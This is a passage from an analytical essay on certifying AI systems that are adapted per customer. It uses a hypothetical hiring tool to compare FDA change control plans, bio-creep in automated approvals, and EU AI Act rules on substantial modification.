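For the hiring tool, the limits might require each adapter to learn only from the employer's own hiring records and to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for sex and for ethnicity on 2,000 fixed test applications. The vendor would run the test automatically on all 1,200 variants. The outside assessor would spend 30 days a year on base models, plus some time reviewing the limits. If 20 employers' adapters failed at each release, the vendor would have to retrain 60 variants a year or pay for up to 600 more days of individual assessment.

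The certificate then proves that the assessor found the limits acceptable, and the test records show whether each variant stayed within them. The certificate doesn't cover behavior that the tests never measured, such as how the tool ranks people returning from long illnesses. It can also be misleading if the vendor adjusts the adapters to pass on the known test applications and they remain biased on others.

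A skeptic could say that this only moves the problem to whoever sets the limits. The provider normally sets them, and it benefits from wide ones. It could also propose limits that sound strict but do little. For instance, "no adapter above rank 16" is easy to check, but a low-rank adapter can still change a model's behavior a great deal.

I accept that this moves the problem, but it moves it somewhere easier to inspect. An assessor can study one set of limits far more closely than 1,200 variants, and can reject it before any applicant is affected. Someone has to choose those limits, but someone also has to choose the tests for a base-model certificate. If the limits are stated as measurable behavior, an outsider can show that a variant broke them, using statistical checks on a sample if there are too many variants to examine.

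This reply depends on an outsider approving the limits. A notified body does this for many medical devices, but the vendor of a self-assessed European hiring tool would both set and approve the limits, so the objection holds there. An employer should give such a certificate little weight unless an independent auditor has reviewed the limits and tested the adapters on applications the vendor has never seen.

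### The running system

Finally, a certificate could stay valid only while the tool's measured results stay within set bounds. Monitoring covers real applicants and the memory, documents and prompts active at the time, which no test before release can fully reproduce. But it shows only how the tool has behaved so far. It provides no evidence on the first day, and by the time it reveals a fault, the tool has already ranked people unfairly.

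It also works badly for small employers. Suppose an employer has 60 applicants a year, half of them women, and each variant ranks about 20 people before the next release replaces it. If the tool selects men 40% of the time and women 20% of the time, it has a 22% chance of selecting at least as many of the ten women as of the ten men. The monitor would then detect no disadvantage to women.

The vendor's work grows with the number of employers. With one check per employer per month and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the vendor would have to investigate about 48 false alarms a year, in addition to the real alarms. It would also need data on applicants' sex and ethnicity from every employer, and some employers may not collect it.

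### Matching the certificate to the adaptation

The best choice depends mostly on whether someone can test the adaptation before it takes effect, and on how much of the evidence about the base model still applies afterward.

| Adaptation | What the certificate should cover | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User settings and custom instructions | Permitted changes | A tester can try a wide range of settings and texts in advance, but not every user's |
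| Memory | Permitted changes to what the software stores and uses, plus monitoring | The notes change too often for anyone to certify each version |
| Retrieval from a customer's documents | Permitted types of document, plus monitoring | The customer may revise files without telling the vendor |
| Customer system prompt | Permitted changes, with a test before each edit takes effect | Edits are deliberate, and one edit can affect many people |
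| Adapter | Permitted changes, with a test of every adapter | The vendor can freeze and test each one, but full assessments would cost too much |
| Full fine-tuning | The individual variant | Training can change all the weights, so the base model's results may no longer apply |
| Continued training on deployment data | Each frozen version where errors could be severe; otherwise permitted changes plus monitoring | The model can drift away from its last test |

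A base-model certificate is enough alone only for customers who use the model as the assessor tested it. For other customers, it saves the assessor from repeating tests for shared faults. A process certificate is worth adding in every row, because permitted changes and monitoring both rely on the vendor to run the tests and keep honest records. The certifier should also be willing to refuse an adaptation that could cause someone to lose or miss out on a job. For example, the vendor could keep the model's memory of each recruiter out of the ranking step, which would be easier to verify than any limit on what the memory may contain.

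## Approving changes in advance: the rules for medical devices

In the United States, the FDA reviews a medical device's predetermined change control plan, or change plan, together with the device. If it accepts both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without asking again. Most of the rules concern products that change over time, but some also cover changes made for a single hospital or patient, the nearest medical equivalent of an employer's adapter.

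### When a changed device needs a new submission

A device usually reaches the US market by one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. De Novo review is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device that have no predicate. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires the manufacturer to prove safety and effectiveness directly. Many low-risk devices skip review, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes.

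After 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for a major change to the intended use. The threshold is lower after premarket approval, when any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement to the original application. The manufacturer can make smaller changes on its own but must document them. Retraining a model could easily cross either threshold, so a company that retrained monthly might need twelve submissions a year.

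Congress created an alternative in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 515C lets a manufacturer make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and may require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

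The FDA finalized its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and published a new version (2025) in August 2025. A law firm alert about the August version, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, copy on Mondaq), shows that the FDA kept the distinctions that matter most for personalized models, between automatic and manual changes and between global and local ones. The guidance isn't binding, and plans are optional. FDA staff emphasized in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that manufacturers can still send a separate submission for each change.

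### The three parts of a change plan

One hypothetical example in the 2024 guidance is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's vital signs suggest that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software on more data to reduce false alarms.

The first part of its plan, the description of modifications, states what will change and by how much. Here the false-alarm rate has to fall significantly, while sensitivity (the share of real episodes the software detects) has to stay within a fixed margin of the original's. The FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test. A change might improve performance, let the device accept images from another make of scanner, or make it work better for a subgroup of its existing patients. No change may alter the device's intended use.

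The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. For the alarm, it would specify how the manufacturer will collect new data, which parts of the model it may retrain and what will trigger retraining. It would also set the measures, statistical methods and pass marks for testing. The manufacturer has to keep test patients separate from training patients, and the FDA generally wants the two groups to come from different sites. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will prevent bias if it reuses test data, because developers can gradually learn what a test set contains.

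Finally, an impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, discusses how one change affects another, and describes the cumulative effect of all the changes. This gets harder when each hospital can choose which changes to adopt. Five optional changes allow 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations. The FDA asks about each change alone and all five together, but it doesn't explicitly ask for a comparison of all 32 combinations.

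### What happens when a change fails or falls outside the plan

If the retrained alarm misses a pass mark, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It can repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the specifics of the plan. Without a limit like this, a manufacturer could keep testing a bad version until it passed by luck.

A change can also work well and still fall outside the plan. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer discovers that the retrained software can predict instability before it begins, and wants to add this to the product's indications for use. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

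If the plan doesn't list a change, the ordinary thresholds apply, and some unlisted changes will be too small to need a submission. A listed change that departs from the protocol will probably need one, because the plan should contain only changes that would have required a submission in the first place. Deviating from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seek seizure or an injunction. (Whether FDA approval protects the manufacturer from patients' lawsuits is a separate question.)

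Editing the plan generally requires a submission as well. FDA staff added in the webinar that a plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorized it with. If the manufacturer significantly changes that device in a way the plan doesn't cover, it has to establish the plan again.

### Automatic changes and local changes

The FDA asks manufacturers to classify each planned change in two ways. A change is manual if a person has to do, review or decide something before the change takes effect, and automatic if software makes it without human involvement. It is uniform if every device gets the same change, and local if devices at different sites or in different patients change differently.

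RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a 2021 handbook for people who work on device regulation, gives an example of a change that is both automatic and local. A program calculates the medication dose that best controls one Parkinson's patient's tremor while limiting side effects, and it keeps adapting as the disease progresses. The table lists this example with other cases.

| | Uniform | Local |
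|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | The manufacturer retrains the intensive-care alarm, tests it and releases one new version to every hospital | The manufacturer retrains a model for certain hospitals and installs it only there |
| **Automatic** | All copies learn from pooled data and update together | The Parkinson's program adjusts itself to one patient |

In the hiring tool, an employer's adapter is a manual local change if someone at the vendor approves it before release. A recruiter's memory is an automatic local change.

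The FDA says that it will consider automatic changes, but that they add complexity and that manufacturers may find it helpful to limit how far an automatic update can go. It also recommends discussing such changes with FDA staff before submitting an application. This leaves manufacturers to propose the limits, and the 2024 guidance gives no example of limits that the FDA would accept. In all six of its examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the changes, and none of the examples involves adapting a device to one individual.

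For local changes, the FDA asks for more detail:

- The plan should say which local factors or conditions justify a different model, and how often the manufacturer expects to update it.
- The plan should identify the sections of the labeling that each local change will affect. Labeling here includes instructions and performance information, not just the sticker on the box.
- The labeling available to a user should describe the version that this user has, including any site-specific changes. It should leave out changes that the manufacturer has not yet made to that version.
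- A new version or model needs a new unique device identifier, the code that US rules require on most devices, if the device has to carry one.

The FDA's sample questions also cover how a doctor reading the device's output will see the version number, how the manufacturer will track adverse events for different updates, and whether it can return a device to an earlier version. These questions make sense for any personalized model, and the hiring vendor could answer most of them with a register like the one carmakers keep. But the FDA mostly leaves the method to the manufacturer. It is most precise about version control for the plan itself, which must have a title and version number that the FDA cites in its authorization letter. When the manufacturer next submits the device, it should also summarize the changes already made under the plan.

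### The ventilator example

The FDA gives an example of a local change to software that recommends ventilator settings. A healthcare provider reads the recommendation and programs the ventilator. When the software was first authorized, the manufacturer had too little data on patients with a particular condition, so its plan includes retraining the model for those patients and improving performance at individual sites. The aim is to keep the volume of air per breath and per minute within a stated range of variation.

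In the first scenario, the manufacturer collects the new data, retrains the model and follows the protocol. It checks the recommendations against patients' outcomes and against harms that inaccurate settings could cause, using the limits on adverse events that it set in advance. The model passes, so the manufacturer can install it at the applicable sites, and only there, without a new submission. It also updates the labeling to explain how the model accounts for local experience and for how common the condition is at those sites.

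In the second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the same model for the same purpose but has to score its recommendations against a different reference standard (the "right answers"). The manufacturer now needs a new submission, even though the model might be just as good, because it has replaced the evaluation method the FDA approved.

The example is less helpful on how much evidence each site needs. Suppose 5% of patients with the condition suffer a harmful event under the old model, and a retrained model doubles that to 10%. A hospital with 40 such patients would expect four events instead of two. By chance, it would still see two or fewer about 22% of the time, and could conclude that nothing had changed. Combining results from several hospitals would enlarge the sample but could hide poor results at one site, as with the 20 biased adapters. A certifier who copies this approach should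 require a minimum sample at each site and refuse the local change where the site can't supply it.

### Which version counts as the predicate

A change plan makes it less obvious which version of a device a later manufacturer should compare its own product with. Section 515C requires the version the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. Suppose the FDA clears a device that detects 85% of cases, and its manufacturer raises this to 91% through planned updates. A competitor that then files a 510(k) naming that device as the predicate must compare its product with the version that detects 85%.

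This rule stops unreviewed changes from becoming the basis for other companies' approvals. If the planned updates had lowered detection to 80%, the competitor would still have to match the 85% version. But it also means a competitor needn't match improvements that patients already have. According to the FDA guidance, if the manufacturer later submits the changed device and the FDA clears it, that version can also serve as a predicate.

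Under the rule, the changed device is legal to sell, but nobody else can rely on it as evidence until the FDA has reviewed it. A certifier of personalized models could also separate permission to run a version from permission to use it as evidence. For the hiring tool, the certifier could let an adapter run once it passes its tests, but still measure new adapters against the audited version.

### How many devices have plans

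Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had change plans, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anesthesiology. US companies made 17 of the 28. The total number of authorized AI devices rose from fewer than 100 in 2018 to over 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. The 2024 share can't simply be applied to that total, because many of those devices predate section 515C.

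These counts don't show whether any plan allows automatic or patient-specific learning. The FDA recommends that each device's public summary describe its planned changes. Buyers can check there, though companies may withhold trade secrets.

A much more conventional update made under a plan was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated model had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before release, they also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the previous one for subgroups of patients. Fibresolve remains a locked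 device, and the plan lets its manufacturer replace one locked model with another.

### How approved updates can make a device worse

A new version can pass a noninferiority test even if it is slightly worse than the old one, as long as the difference is within a set margin. If each version is tested only against the one before it, small losses can add up. Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. At three releases a year, a hiring tool that lost one percentage point of accuracy each time would lose 15 points in five years without failing a test with a one-point margin.

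Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated what happens when a regulator automates approvals. They scored models on sensitivity and specificity. An update was acceptable if it was no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one:

m<sub>k</sub>(new) ≥ m<sub>k</sub>(old) − 0.05 for both measures, and m<sub>k</sub>(new) > m<sub>k</sub>(old) for at least one

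Here m<sub>k</sub> is the model's score on measure k. This rule can approve a series of updates that together make the model worse. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but after two of them the model was 1.25 points worse on both measures.

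In another simulation, the proposed models improved for the first 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with several approval policies. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved model.

| Approval policy | Steady decline, 200 rounds | Rise and fall, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
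| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with every approved version and limit errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the simulation of steady decline, comparing each update only with the latest version lowered sensitivity by about seven percentage points. Out of 1,000 people with the disease, the final model would miss 285 instead of 212. Comparing only with the original version prevented most of that loss but did badly in the other simulation, because once the models had improved well beyond the original, an update could be much worse than the latest version and still pass.

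The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each modified device with both the original and the most recent version. This is better than either comparison alone, but a device that had improved from 70% to 80% sensitivity could still slide back toward 70% in small steps, because each version would be close to the last and better than the original. Requiring every update to be acceptable against all earlier approved versions prevents this.

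The successful policy in the table also limits errors from repeated testing. If a test wrongly passes an unacceptable update 5% of the time, a manufacturer that submits 20 such updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming the tests are independent. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the manufacturer an error budget. Each new set of tests uses part of the budget, and the manufacturer gets that part back once the tests are old enough. In their simulations, this kept the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds to at most 0.2.

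The cautious policy can delay improvements. When developers retrained a model on steadily accumulating data, average sensitivity over 40 rounds was 82.5% under this policy, compared with 92.2% when the regulator approved everything. Both ended at about 95%, but patients in the earlier rounds got a worse model under the cautious policy. The policy also relies on patients staying broadly similar over time. When changing conditions repeatedly reversed which of two models was better, the policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while never updating would have given 77.3%. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automated approvals in between.

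Their error budget also covers only one sequence of updates. If the hiring vendor gave each of its 400 employers a separate budget of 0.2, the scheme would allow up to 80 bad approvals in total over 15 releases (five years). A certifier who wants a limit for the whole product has to set one budget across all the employers, which makes each adapter's test stricter and requires more data.

### Change rules in the EU and the UK

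EU device law also turns on how much a device has changed. According to the RAPS handbook's chapter on AI, a manufacturer must decide whether a new release is significantly different and, if it is, carry out a new conformity assessment before selling it. A hospital that develops a machine-learning device for its own use has the same duty. The handbook dates from 2021, so a certifier should check its account against later amendments. (The EU AI Act has a separate exception for learning that the provider planned in advance.)

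The handbook covers changes made by users more fully than the FDA guidance does. In one example, a hospital uses an AI tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital starts recording two more blood measurements, which the manufacturer has already shown to be valid inputs. The hospital can then train its own copy of the tool on them, following the manufacturer's protocol. It might retrain the model outside patient care, check it, and put a locked version into use, with the option of returning to the factory settings. The manufacturer remains responsible for the device.

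The answer changes if the hospital goes beyond the manufacturer's limits. Another example is a tool that reads the output of laboratory tests on plant, animal or human samples. A second company trains it further to be especially good at reading a test for the virus that causes COVID-19. Reading that test is within the tool's general abilities, but the new claim is more specific and requires higher performance. The handbook treats this as a significant change, and whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal responsibilities. By this reasoning, an employer that trained a general ranking tool to select airline pilots would be making a new claim, even though the tool would still be ranking applicants.

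*From Bench to Bedside* records that the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, issued principles for good machine-learning practice with the FDA and Health Canada in 2021. Shared principles may help a manufacturer prepare similar evidence for all three regulators, but they don't authorize changes to a device as a plan does.

### Whether continued learning is research on patients

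A change plan deals with the safety of an update. Some bioethicists argue that a device that keeps learning from patients is part of a research project, and that regulators should have addressed this first. If the bioethicists are right, an ethics board would have to review the learning, and patients would normally have to consent to it.

Their argument starts from the Belmont Report, a founding document of US research ethics. It distinguishes medical practice, which aims solely at the patient's well-being, from research, which aims at knowledge that applies more generally. Training a model on patients' data before it goes on sale looks like research. Training it further after sale is essentially the same process, so it should count as research too. The further training usually benefits only later patients, because a locked copy of the device would have given the current patient the same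 recommendation.

The label matters partly because a manufacturer whose product improves with more data has a reason to encourage its use on people who don't need it, especially people with rare conditions. Doctors might also order extra tests to supply the model with outcomes, and the privacy risk grows with the amount of data collected.

The conflict of interest remains even if an approved plan keeps the risk low, as manufacturers could argue, and the plan exists because an update might go wrong. A better argument for manufacturers is that hospitals routinely study their own results to improve care, and ethics boards often treat this as quality improvement instead of research. That seems right for a model that learns at one hospital to serve that hospital's patients, but it is less convincing when a manufacturer collects data from many hospitals to improve a product it sells everywhere.

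The argument would also classify routine hospital planning as research if using the same process were enough. A hospital can use the same statistics for a research paper and for deciding how many nurses it needs in January. The purpose of the learning and the burden on patients are better guides to whether it is research. Even if the learning is research, an ethics board could accept spoken consent or waive consent where the risk is small, so patients wouldn't necessarily have to sign a form for every scan.

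Supporters of the argument make an exception for devices that learn from one patient solely to treat that patient, such as an implant that adapts to its owner's seizures. The exception does not apply if the manufacturer also uses the results to improve other people's devices.

Pooling data from all patients gives the regulator a single version to test, but the case for treating it as research is strongest, and the shared model may work badly for some of the patients who contributed data. Learning from each patient separately is easier to justify to that patient, but it gives the regulator a different version to test for each one.

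## Deciding whether an adaptation needs a new assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no separate approval for a change plan like the one in US device law. The provider describes the changes it expects in its first conformity assessment, and a change that it left out may require a new one. To decide whether an adaptation does, a certifier can ask three questions in order:

1. Is the system high-risk? If it isn't, the Act requires no conformity assessment.
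2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the first assessment? If it did, and the change stays within the plan, no new assessment is due.
3. If it didn't, does the change affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alter the system's intended purpose? Either is enough to make the change a substantial modification.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale or first use that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or changes its intended purpose. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

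Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this applies whether the provider will distribute the modified system further or the current deployer will keep using it. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rule by arguing that it changed only one employer's copy.

### When the rules start to apply

The requirements apply to listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set both dates. European Parliament Research gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date, but the official text records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July.

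Systems already on sale before these dates are exempt until their designs change significantly. Recital 177 of the original Act describes a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so a vendor that starts selling its hiring tool in early 2027 faces much the same test. But an exempt tool may never have had a conformity assessment, which would leave the vendor with no earlier document that planned for the change. If the vendor replaces the base model three times a year, the exemption might last only until the first replacement after 2 December 2027. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems don't change.

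### Whether the system is high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. The Act also lists uses in eight areas, including employment, that generally make a system high-risk. A provider can claim that a system for a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasons, and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules, can disagree.

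The provider can't claim this if the system profiles people, according to the text reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will do a job. A tool that ranks applicants profiles them almost by definition, so it is high-risk.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that gives all its employees such an assistant. Staff in human resources use it to summarize CVs, and some start using it to compare candidates' skills and degrees, although they still rank the candidates themselves. It is unclear at what point this use becomes high-risk. Because nobody assessed the assistant for hiring in the first place, there is also no audited version to compare it with. (If an employer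 does turn it into a hiring tool, the employer may take on the provider's duties.)

Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a project that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The paper favors keeping routine updates outside the reassessment rules, which would suit those companies, but its examples are useful to certifiers whether or not they agree with it.

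The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, address this first question. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines will influence regulators, although they aren't strictly binding. The guidelines cover only classification, and Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on complying with the obligations is to follow separately.

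### One system or four hundred

Because the definition covers only changes to a system already on the market, its effect on a new employer's adapter depends on what counts as one system. If all 400 variants are one system, the adapter changes that system, and the vendor can ask whether it planned the change. If each variant is a separate system, the new employer's variant is a new system, so the definition doesn't apply and the variant needs its own first assessment.

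The definition doesn't specify whether variants adapted for different employers count as one system or several. Treating them as one is more workable, because treating them separately would require a full assessment for every employer, even if their adapters barely differed. It also makes the vendor's original plan much more important, since that plan has to cover employers who become customers later.

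### Whether a plan can cover adapters that don't exist yet

The Act's exception for planned changes in systems that keep learning is in Article 43(4). The provider must have "pre-determined" the changes to the system and its performance at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds two details. It describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and it requires the provider to have assessed the changes as well as determined them. (Recitals help people interpret an EU law but can't override its articles.)

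The exception would clearly suit a tool that adjusted its rankings after each hiring decision, within limits the provider had tested. It suits the vendor in the example less clearly. At the first assessment, the vendor knows that it will train an adapter for each employer, and it knows the method and the type of data, but it hasn't seen any of the results.

On a broad reading, it is enough for the provider to plan the training procedure, even without knowing what weights it will produce. Nobody can know exactly what a system that keeps learning will learn, so an exception that required this would never apply. This reading therefore requires the provider to determine only the kind of change and the limits on performance in advance. The provider may not need the exception at all, because Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system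 keeps learning.

On a narrow reading, planning the training doesn't amount to predetermining the change. Article 43(4) refers to changes in the system "and its performance", so the vendor would have to determine in advance how accurate and fair the adapted tool will be. The recital also calls for the change to be assessed during the conformity assessment, which is impossible if the adapter doesn't exist yet. The adapter doesn't adapt "automatically" either, since an engineer trains, freezes and installs it. The memory the tool keeps for each recruiter fits the recital's description of learning better, even though it doesn't change the model's weights.

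Both readings fail when taken to an extreme. Under the broad reading, a vendor could write "we will train the model on each customer's data" and exempt any result, including 20 adapters that select women half as often as men. Under the narrow reading, the exception would cover almost nothing, because a learning system's future state never exists at the first assessment.

The most defensible position is a middle one, in which a plan should cover a new adapter only if the vendor set measurable limits, tried the procedure on a varied group of employers during the first assessment, and checks each new adapter against the limits before release. This is close to Schnurr's interpretation for systems that learn from their users, which exempts learning from reassessment only while it stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. The Act doesn't specify how tight the vendor's limits must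 be or how many employers the trial must include, and a regulator could prefer the narrow reading.

Makers of hiring tools assess their own products, so the vendor also decides whether an adaptation needs a new assessment. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more of the listed uses. Until it does, a buyer should ask to see the planned changes in the technical documentation. If the documentation doesn't describe them, the vendor can't rely on the exception for learning systems and will need another record to show that it planned the adapters.

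### When a change affects compliance

Article 3(23) covers a change by which compliance "is affected" and sets no minimum size for the effect. Recital 128 is stricter because it covers changes that "may affect" compliance. Under the recital's wording, a vendor would have to reassess a risky change even if it turned out to be harmless.

Schnurr suggests that regulators look for new functions that add risk, significant changes in performance, and significant changes in properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability. These effects can come from several places:

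- the model, for example through fine-tuning or additional kinds of input;
- the software around it, for example through new tools, data sources or system prompts;
- safeguards, such as content filters;
- the organization, for example through changes to human oversight.

An employer that stopped having a recruiter review the tool's rejections could therefore affect compliance without touching the software.

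A certifier can compare an adapted model's accuracy with the accuracy the vendor declared. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires providers to declare levels of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. If the vendor declared 85% accuracy and the model reaches only 79% on the same measure with an adapter, the vendor can hardly argue that compliance is unaffected. An adapter could also keep overall accuracy at 85% while making the model less accurate for one ethnic group, and the declared figure will show this only if the vendor reports it by group.

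Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle, which covers change over time but doesn't explicitly require the tool to perform equally well for all 400 employers. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the article's robustness and cybersecurity rules as requiring systems to withstand disruptions to performance, and identify legal shortcomings in those rules. A badly trained adapter may not look like a disruption, because it can run smoothly while ranking people unfairly from the start.

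Testing for ethnic bias requires data that employers may be reluctant to collect. The European Union's 2026 amendments let both providers and deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity, but only when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A vendor therefore may not be able to keep one set of real applicants' data to test every later adapter, and may need synthetic applications for some tests.

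### Feedback loops in systems that keep learning

Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

The hiring tool could easily create a feedback loop. Suppose it ranks women slightly too low at one employer, so recruiters interview and hire fewer of them. If the vendor then retrains the adapter on the employer's latest hires, treating them as examples of good candidates, the new adapter learns from decisions that the old one influenced.

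If the impact ratio for women started at 1 and fell by 5% at each retraining, it would be about 0.81 after the fourth retraining and 0.77 after the fifth. With three releases a year, it would drop below 0.8 in less than two years, even though the effect of each update would be small. To weaken this feedback loop, the vendor could exclude hires that the tool strongly influenced from the retraining data, or have people judge a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's ranking.

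Schnurr raises the same concern about small updates in general and suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessments. A certifier would check whether a series of changes together amounts to a substantial modification, even if no single change does. This would add work, but it could catch a gradual decline like bio-creep in medical devices.

A vendor that relies on the exception for systems that keep learning should expect the feedback rule to apply as well. Calling the adapters continued learning to claim the exception, but separate frozen models when dealing with bias, would be inconsistent.

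### Four changes to the hiring tool

In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes video recordings of candidates. If the first assessment didn't cover these changes, they are likely a substantial modification.

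The table applies four simpler but less certain versions of the case to the 400-employer tool. Schnurr leaves them open, so the last column shows the answers that seem most reasonable under the Act's wording.

| Change | Could the vendor have planned for it? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| An employer extends the tool from entry-level jobs to all jobs | Yes, by testing it on the other jobs | New assessment unless the first one covered those jobs |
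| The vendor retrains an adapter on the latest 12 months of applications | Yes, by setting limits and testing the procedure | No new assessment if the adapter stays within the limits |
| An employer changes the scoring weights or the shortlist cut-off | Yes, by testing the settings it offers | No new assessment within the tested range |
| The vendor replaces the base model with a newer one | Only partly, since the new model may not exist yet | Usually a new assessment |

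An employer that extends a hiring tool from entry-level jobs to all jobs is still using it for recruitment, so it hasn't moved from one listed use to another. Schnurr would generally treat a move between listed uses as substantial but finds an expansion within one use ambiguous. The European Commission's published definition of intended purpose helps resolve this ambiguity because it includes the "specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If all of these mention only entry-level jobs, using the tool to choose accountants alters its purpose. A vendor could avoid this by advertising the tool for every job, but it would then have to show that it works for all of them.

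**Fresh data.** Even routine retraining on the same kind of data may shift performance between demographic groups, because last year's applicants may differ from the previous year's. The vendor can use the same safeguards as a medical change plan, with separate test data and comparisons against both the audited version and the previous adapter.

**New scoring weights.** Scoring weights here are the importance the employer gives to factors such as experience and qualifications, not the numbers inside the model. Changing them or the cut-off can affect bias even though the model stays the same. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. With a cut-off of 50 points, the tool shortlists 500 men and 420 women, an impact ratio of 0.84. With a cut-off of 60, it might shortlist 160 men and 115 women, a ratio of 0.72. Schnurr's retailer lowers the cut-off, which would reduce the disparity in this example,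 but another employer could use the same menu to raise the cut-off. The vendor should test combinations of settings and block those outside the tested range.

**A new base model.** Schnurr's version significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The exception for continued learning is a poor fit because the change comes from replacing the model, rather than from the model learning through use. Recital 128 gives a change of "operating system or software architecture" as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and replacing the base model is at least as serious. A vendor could argue that it planned for replacements by writing strict acceptance tests in advance. That argument is more convincing for a new minor version of the same model than for a different company's model, which may fail in ways the tests don't cover. Every employer's adapter would also need retraining, and the vendor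 would have to retest it.

The vendor might want to try the new model on a tenth of applicants before releasing it to everyone. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a regulator could treat the trial as use of a modified system. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems but requires a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. Sending some applicants to an unassessed model without telling them would be hard to justify under these requirements.

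### Older product rules and the missing guidelines

The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission hadn't published them when Schnurr's paper appeared in June 2026, and doesn't appear to have done so by early December. Until it does, the best guide is the older EU product law that the concept comes from.

The Commission's "Blue Guide" of 2022 explains how EU product rules work. As Schnurr summarizes it, a modified product counts as new if all of the following are true:

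- Someone has changed its original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
- A company makes the modified product available, or someone puts it into service.

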